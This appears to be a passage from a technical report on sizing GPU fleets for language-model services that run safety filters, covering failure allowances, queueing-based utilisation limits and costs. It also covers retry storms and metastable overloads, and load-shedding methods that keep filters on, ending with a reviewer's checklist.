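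and divide the number of servers by A. With 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and two days to replace a part, A is 98.7%, so a fleet that needs 100 servers should have 102. They also list a rule of thumb of 5% extra, from a study of 1,056 GPUs.

The formula covers the average number of broken servers, and the actual number is often higher. If failures are independent, a fleet of 102 has fewer than 100 working servers about 14% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a fleet of 105, which favours the 5% rule. However, being one server short in a large pool does little damage if the pool otherwise stays below 85%.

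Neither allowance covers the loss of a whole site. O'Reilly's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, identifies overload as the most common cause of cascading failures, in which one failure overloads the surviving servers until they fail too. In its example, one cluster fails and the load on another rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests per second, which is more than it can handle. The same 20% increase would take a cluster from 85% to 102% of its capacity. If a service spreads its load evenly over three sites, each must run below 57% so that the remaining two stay under an 85% ceiling when one fails.

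### Room for growth

The operator also needs enough spare capacity to last until new servers arrive. If traffic may grow by 20% in that time, utilization can be at most about 71% today to stay within an 85% ceiling. Google engineers advise planning for unexpected growth as well as forecast growth.

A planning tool can show how much traffic a fleet can absorb. Chen and colleagues simulated a fleet of H100 GPUs with separate pools for short and long requests and a target of half a second for the time to first token. As traffic rose 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests per second, the number of GPUs needed rose less than sixfold, from 4 to 23. The 7-GPU fleet sized for 100 requests per second would need more GPUs before traffic reached 130, and the 10-GPU fleet sized for 150 would need more before it reached 185.

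Operators can also use these thresholds to estimate roughly whether a fleet has room for a filter. A filter that adds 23.7% to the work has about the same effect as 23.7% more traffic. The first fleet would carry the equivalent of 124 requests per second, which is within its limit, while the second would carry 186 and need another GPU.

### One fleet from traffic to server count

Suppose a service runs Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on A100 GPUs. It receives 200 requests per second at its peak, and the operator expects 20% growth before new servers arrive. No more than 1% of requests may wait longer than a second for a GPU. The filter has its own pool and checks each request once, taking 50 milliseconds on average. No more than 0.1% of checks may miss the 500-millisecond time limit.

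Nie and colleagues recommend estimating the number of GPUs as

λ / (μρ),

where μ is the highest rate one GPU can sustain and ρ is the target utilisation, 90% in their example. In their test with prompts and replies of up to 1,600 tokens, eight A100s completed 26.71 requests per second, or 3.34 each. At 240 requests per second, the model keeps 71.9 GPUs busy. Buying the bare minimum of 72 would leave almost no headroom.

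The delay target determines ρ. In this example, the service assigns requests to GPUs in turn, as in the eight-GPU test, so each GPU has its own queue. With a full cache, a GPU holds about 98 requests for roughly 30 seconds each. If each of those 98 slots counts as a server and arrivals are random, the Erlang C formula gives a maximum ρ of about 80%. The model pool therefore needs 240 / (3.34 × 0.8), or 90 GPUs.

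The filter receives 240 checks per second and keeps 12 GPUs busy. Thirteen would be enough by the formula, with 0.04% of checks late. But if one of them failed, the other 12 would be fully loaded and the queue would grow without limit. The operator therefore applies the 85% cap to this pool, which gives 15 GPUs.

| | Model pool | Filter pool |
|---|---|---|
| Peak now | 200 requests/s | 200 checks/s |
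| Peak after growth | 240 requests/s | 240 checks/s |
| Capacity of one GPU | 3.34 requests/s | 20 checks/s |
| GPUs kept busy | 71.9 | 12 |
| Utilisation ceiling | 80% | 85% |
| GPUs needed | 90 | 15 |
| With 5% extra for failures | 95 | 16 |

The total is 111 GPUs. If all the model's GPUs shared one queue, almost no request would wait, and the operator could use the 85% cap for that pool too. It would then need 85 GPUs instead of 90 before the allowance for failures.

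Operators should measure a GPU's capacity with a load test rather than predict it, because an error as large as the 8% in one of Nie and colleagues' predictions would use up most of a 10% margin.

### Why no single percentage suits every service

In the examples above, the safe utilisation ranges from 1% to 98%, depending on the pool size, the time limit and the number of checks per task. It also depends on how much requests differ in length.

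Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s serving coding agents whose requests took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Utilisation was only about 30%, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 1,052 milliseconds to produce a first token, missing the 1-second target. Long requests occupied places in the batch for minutes and held up the others. The fleet was adequate according to the planner's formula, and the problem appeared only in a simulation of individual requests.

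Splitting the fleet into one pool for short requests and another for long ones, with one additional GPU, cut the figure to 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones. Another simulation of the same divided fleet gave 495 milliseconds overall, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but every result met the target. The traffic was synthetic and the original fleet missed the target by only 5%, but the experiment still shows that an operator can't assume a fleet at 30% is safe.

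Spare capacity does not shorten every delay. In another of these simulations, reading the longest prompts took 300 to 600 milliseconds against a target of 500, so extra GPUs made no difference.

Memory needs spare capacity of its own. Dong and Cao prove that, under their scheduler, the expected number of cache overflows falls exponentially with the square of the cache size, as long as the average load stays a fixed fraction below the limit. The rate also depends on a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give, so the result supports leaving slack but doesn't determine how much.

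The best margin also depends on what a delay costs. van Leeuwaarden and colleagues find the cheapest β by minimising

rβ + P(wait)/β,

where r is the cost of running a server for an hour divided by the cost of keeping one request waiting for an hour. The table assumes that a server costs $2 per hour and the load is 100.

| Cost of an hour of waiting | Best β | Servers | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
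| $2 | 0.85 | 109 | 92% |
| $20 | 1.67 | 117 | 85% |
| $200 | 2.47 | 125 | 80% |

A hundredfold increase in the cost of delay justifies only 16 more servers, so an operator with a large pool doesn't need a precise estimate of what users' time is worth. The formula leaves out the harm from unscreened text, which can be far greater than the cost of delay, so a fail-open filter pool still needs a separate limit on late checks.

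### What the margin costs

Chen and colleagues use an illustrative 2026 price of $19,400 per year for an A100, which puts the example fleet of 111 GPUs at about $2.15 million a year. Even at the peak after growth, 27 of these GPUs would be idle on average, at a cost of about $525,000 a year. At today's peak, about 41 are idle. Actual costs vary widely, because rental prices for A100s and H100s range from about $1.50 to $7 an hour, according to the paper.

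Idle GPUs also use electricity. In the paper's power model, an H100 draws about 304 watts when serving one request and 583 when serving 128. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 304 watts all year costs only about $270, so nearly all the cost of spare capacity is the hardware.

Operators who can rent servers by the hour don't have to pay for peak capacity all night. They can apply the square-root rule to the load at each time of day, but the load lags behind arrivals because earlier requests are still running. The lag hardly matters for 30-second requests, but when agents run for several minutes, the number of busy servers peaks noticeably later than the arrival rate. In a simulation by van Leeuwaarden and colleagues, setting the number of servers from the expected number of requests in progress kept the share of delayed requests close to the target, while setting it from the current arrival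 rate let that share fluctuate.

### When a cheaper filter is the better purchase

An operator can also create headroom by using a filter that needs less compute. In the example, a filter with 1% overhead could run on the model's own GPUs. The service would then need 96 GPUs instead of 111, saving $291,000 a year. A service with a tenth of the traffic might save only two or three GPUs, or roughly $50,000 a year, which may not pay for the engineers' time.

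The comparison is fair only if the filter that uses less compute protects users equally well. Anthropic's recent classifiers show that this is possible. Before switching, the operator should test the new filter on attacks and on its own traffic, and plan capacity for the highest escalation rate it expects.

A faster filter is the only solution when the check itself is too slow for the time limit. With a 300-millisecond limit and exponentially distributed check times averaging 50 milliseconds, 0.25% of checks are late even if every server is idle. Halving the average check time reduces this to less than 0.001%, while doubling the number of servers doesn't reduce it.

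Buying more servers is the better choice when the filter accounts for little of the load. If the model alone uses 88% of a pool with an 85% limit, the pool would be over its limit even without the filter. The operator then needs more GPUs, a more efficient model or fewer requests.

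## Keeping the filter on when demand exceeds capacity

Even a fleet with generous headroom can run out of capacity, for example when a data centre fails at the busiest hour. The operator then has to reduce the work. It could remove the safety filter, or it could shed load, which means rejecting or postponing some requests so that the servers can handle the rest properly.

### What removal saves compared with rejection

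A filter that runs on the model's own servers accounts for f/(1 + f) of their work. The table compares the two options for a pool where demand is 105% of capacity with the filter on.

| | f = 1% | f = 23.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's share of the work | 1% | 19% |
| Load after removing the filter | 104% | 85% |
| Rejections needed to reach 85%, filter on | 19% | 19% |
| Rejections needed to reach 85%, filter off | 18% | none |

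If the operator removes the 1% filter, it still has to reject requests. It saves fewer than one in a hundred from rejection and leaves all the requests it serves unscreened. With the 23.7% filter, the operator can either serve everyone unscreened or keep the filter and reject some requests. Rejecting 19% lowers utilisation to 85%, but a large pool doesn't need to reject that many. In a pool of 100 servers, rejecting 10% lowers utilisation to 94.5%, where the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of less than a tenth of a service time. Going down to 85% mainly helps to clear a backlog sooner.

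Skipping a check frees much less capacity than rejecting a request. To serve one more request, the operator has to leave about 5 unscreened with the 23.7% filter, or about 101 with the 1% filter. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and a needless rejection costs ten cents, as in the earlier example, skipping the 23.7% filter is worthwhile only if a harmful reply does less than about $19 of damage. For the 1% filter, the threshold is about $1.

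If the filter runs on its own servers, removing it frees no capacity for the model. Removing it would end any queue at the filter, but so would rejecting requests before they reach the filter.

Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on running large services, warns that a server can become overloaded just by rejecting requests if a rejection takes nearly as much work as an answer. This is unlikely for a language model, because sending an error takes far less work than writing a reply. A bigger danger is that clients resend the rejected requests.

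### Why an overload can outlast its trigger

In a retry storm, clients repeat requests that have failed or taken too long, which adds load when the servers have no spare capacity. Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of three layers that each make up to four attempts, so one user action can cause 64 attempts on a database.

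*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. In one example, a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, clients start retrying, and the load doubles to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, although users are making no more requests than before.

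This is a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop sustains the overload. The paper that introduced the framework, quoted in Brooker (2021), treats the loop rather than the trigger as the root cause. So removing a new filter may not end the overload, even if adding it was the trigger.

Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers shed load directly in more than 55% of the recoveries. The failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. The cases come mainly from public reports of severe outages, so they don't show how often an ordinary overload becomes a metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, describes such failures as rare.

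*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reproduced the problem on a language-model server. The load was 60% of capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60%. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. With retries off, service from the 7-billion-parameter model recovered within 8 to 9 minutes. With retries on, the server answered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst. Each call became four attempts, so the load was 4 × 60%, or 240% of capacity.

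If a filter with 23.7% overhead had been part of this load, removing it would have lowered the load from 240% to 194% of capacity. The service would still have been down, and any replies it delivered would have been unscreened.

Cancelling abandoned requests wasn't enough either. Across three models, the server answered between 13% and 38% of the calls that arrived after the burst. The queue was about 120 seconds long, so the retries that reached the GPU typically did so less than half a second before the client gave up. The server then aborted the attempt, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Cancellation helps a filter, as calculated earlier, but the gateway also has to limit retries.

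Recovery depended on how the backlog compared with the clients' time limit. Despite the retries, all three models recovered after a burst that left 54 seconds of work, but none did after one that left 182 seconds. A filter with a 500-millisecond limit would have a backlog as long as its limit much sooner, after about 10 seconds at 105% load in the earlier example. A gateway that retries late checks could therefore keep its filter pool overloaded long after a very short burst.

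### How a lost cache can keep agents waiting

A server for AI agents can stay degraded after a burst of traffic ends, even without retries. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, ran pairs of tests with identical traffic, except that one test in each pair had five minutes of extra sessions. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the server with the burst stayed degraded for the remaining 70 minutes.

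Slow replies kept so many sessions open at once that their key-value caches no longer fitted in memory. The server then had to reprocess nearly every conversation from the start at each turn, which made replies slower still. In a typical pair, 95% of prompt text came from the cache without the burst and 12% with it.

Huang and Liu estimated that the backlog could shrink only if fewer than about 0.013 new sessions arrived per second, but 0.035 were arriving. A filter that added 23.7% to the work would lower this threshold to about 0.011, so removing the filter would only raise it back to 0.013.

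Limiting new sessions restored 1 of 7 collapsed servers, while pausing some active sessions between turns restored all 7 within about 6 minutes. Sessions that arrived in the next 20 minutes were still slow, taking a median of about 12 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on servers that had never collapsed.

Both experiments used synthetic traffic on single GPUs, so they are good evidence for the mechanisms but not for how often production services get stuck.

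### Ways to shed load, in order of use

Operators should limit the queue's length before an overload begins. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than about half the number of requests a server can work on at once. Users whose requests exceed the limit get an error immediately instead of after a long wait.

The limit has to be well below the time clients will wait. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a limit of 338 requests, or 120 seconds of work, restored service in only two of four runs. A limit of 100, or about 36 seconds of work, restored it in both runs. The table compares the limit with other controls on the same model. The middle column counts replies that arrived within 14 minutes.

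| Control | Calls from the burst answered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | No |
| Limit of 100 in the model server | 41% | Yes |
| Limit on retries, 10% of first attempts | 51–54% | Yes |
| Limit of 100 in the gateway, newest requests first, with cancellation | 93–94% | Yes |
| Joining each retry to its original request | 100% | Yes |

Serving the newest requests first favors the clients most likely to be still waiting, though it seems unfair. Joining a retry to its original request avoids doing the work twice, and no call is lost. But nearly half of the burst's calls took more than two minutes, so joining retries suits an agent that needs every answer better than a person at a keyboard. This method also failed when the server cancelled abandoned requests immediately, because the retry then had nothing to join.

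Which requests to refuse depends on the operator's priorities. Favouring short ones helps more people at the expense of those with long documents. *Cascade* (2026) reports that in a test with Llama-3-405B, such a policy met the time target for 83.4% of prompts under 1,000 tokens, up from 62.8%. For prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the figure fell from 34.2% to 16.3%. If the longest 5% of requests made up a quarter of the work, an operator could free a fifth of capacity by rejecting 4% of all requests.

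Batch work, such as summarising an archive overnight, can often wait. If it makes up 20% of the load, postponing all of it cuts the pool's load from 105% to 84% of capacity without refusing anyone who is waiting for a reply. The results arrive later, and the filter still has to check them. Postponing a little of everything is less useful. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) found that mildly deferring all kinds of requests hid the overload in the queue, and that more useful work was completed when the most compute-intensive requests were deferred or rejected first.

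The operator can also reduce the resources each reply uses. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which favours higher-ranked pages under heavy load and may lose some accuracy. A language model can write shorter replies. With 800-token prompts, cutting replies from 800 tokens to 680 reduces cache use by 19%, by the cache formula of Nie and colleagues. Where cache memory is the bottleneck, this saves as much as removing the heavier filter. Users get less detail. Asking the model to be brief is safer than truncating its reply, because an abrupt cut-off could break a program that an agent is writing.

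Sending some requests to a smaller model has a similar effect. If that model needs a quarter of the computation and is already loaded, sending it 31% of requests lowers the pool's load from 105% to 85% with the 23.7% filter still on. The users who sent those requests get weaker answers. The smaller model may also be easier to trick, which is another reason to keep the filter.

Switching to a check that uses less compute should be the last option because it weakens protection. Replacing a filter that adds 23.7% overhead with a probe that adds 0.1% reduces load almost as much as removing the filter, and the probe still screens every request, though less accurately. Dropping the second stage of a cascade can save much less. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage accounted for 77% of the filter's compute, so running it alone would have saved only about 1.5% of the model's compute. For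 the most severe harms, rejecting the request is safer than relying on the weaker check.

### Would a feature-saving scheme turn off the filter?

Some companies plan for overload by deciding in advance which features they can do without. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's system for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Engineers attach a switch to each dispensable feature, such as the model that ranks comments, and operators turn off groups of these features in an emergency. The three emergency levels are meant to cut a product's demand by 5%, 10% and 20%. In October 2022, operators used the first two to get Facebook through a surge, then restored the features about 85 minutes after the first step. Meza and colleagues rate this method's effect on users as low and the effect of dropping requests as high.

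They name no safety filter among these features, and the product's core functions must stay on. But the method for choosing which other features to turn off could still select a filter. Product teams compare the resources saved by turning off a feature with changes in how much people use the product, including comments, viewing time and time in the app. Turning off a filter saves processor time, and people who no longer see refusals may use the product more.

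Rare harm would probably not appear in such a test. Meta's small trials cover 0.01% to 2% of users for up to 36 hours. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in a million is for help with a weapon, a one-day trial on 1% of traffic has about a 1% chance of including such a request.

How much turning off a filter helps also depends on the filter's size. Turning off a filter that adds 23.7% to the work would cut the total by 19%, almost the whole target for Meta's most severe level. Turning off one that adds 1% would be pointless because it wouldn't meet even the 5% target.

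Google ranks requests by how much users would notice a failure, and an overloaded server rejects the lowest ranks first. By default, a call to another server inherits the rank of the request that caused it, so a safety check ranks as high as the user's prompt. An engineer could override this and give the check a low rank, because users usually don't notice when a check is missing. Overloaded filter servers might then reject checks while the model servers still accept prompts, and a fail-open service would deliver the replies unscreened.

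Google's book on secure and reliable systems recommends identifying the features that a service should try to sustain under any load. Operators should list filters against serious harm among them, because choosing features by engagement figures or visible failures would leave these filters out. Operators may reasonably treat a profanity filter as dispensable. The service should also refuse a prompt if it can't run a required check on it, even when the check was disabled to reduce load.

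### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask the operator for evidence of five practices.

1. The team measures the unscreened share and has an alarm on it. The count should include timeouts, crashes and deliberate switch-offs. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, spread evenly, and tolerates 0.1% unscreened. It then expects about 3.5 unscreened requests in five minutes. An alarm at 12 would go off by chance only about once a fortnight if the failures were independent. The team should also regularly send a prompt that the filter ought to block along every route to the model. This can reveal a filter that never ran, as with Anthropic's contractor traffic.

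2. Load tests run with the filters and client retries on, and continue past the breaking point. tianpan.co warns that teams often give filters too little capacity, so the filter saturates before the model. Google recommends testing both sudden and gradual increases, and checking whether the service recovers when the load returns to normal. The team should count the requests that reach the servers, including retries. In Zhang and Wang's traces, vLLM's own counter missed a third to half of the prompt tokens that the server processed, because it records a prompt only when the first word of the reply appears.

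3. A named person must approve any switch-off, and it expires automatically. At Meta, every switch has an engineer on call, and an incident manager decides which to use. Expiry needs a plan, because turning a filter with 23.7% overhead back on too early would restart the overload. For an 85% ceiling, the load without the filter must first fall to 69%, as calculated earlier. If it hasn't fallen by the deadline, the service should reject requests and turn the filter back on, not extend the switch-off.

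4. Recording continues when blocking stops. Running the classifier without acting on its verdicts frees no capacity, so during an overload the service should store the conversations, subject to its privacy rules, and check them later. An hour of traffic at the 105% peak needs about 20% of the pool's capacity for an hour of checking. At night, with the pool at 60% and a ceiling of 85%, that would take about 50 minutes. The log should also record who switched the filter off, when and why.

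5. The team has rehearsed a restart. Google's procedure is to fix the original problem, cut traffic to as little as 1% if servers keep crashing, wait for most of them to become healthy, and then raise traffic gradually. Huang and Liu also recommend a gradual return, because a restart empties the cache: in one of their five tests, clearing it was enough to cause a lasting collapse. The filter servers should start first, so that the model never receives traffic that nothing can screen. Meta tests its feature switches on all users every quarter, but doing the same with a filter's off switch would leave real traffic unscreened, so the team should rehearse that step with artificial requests.
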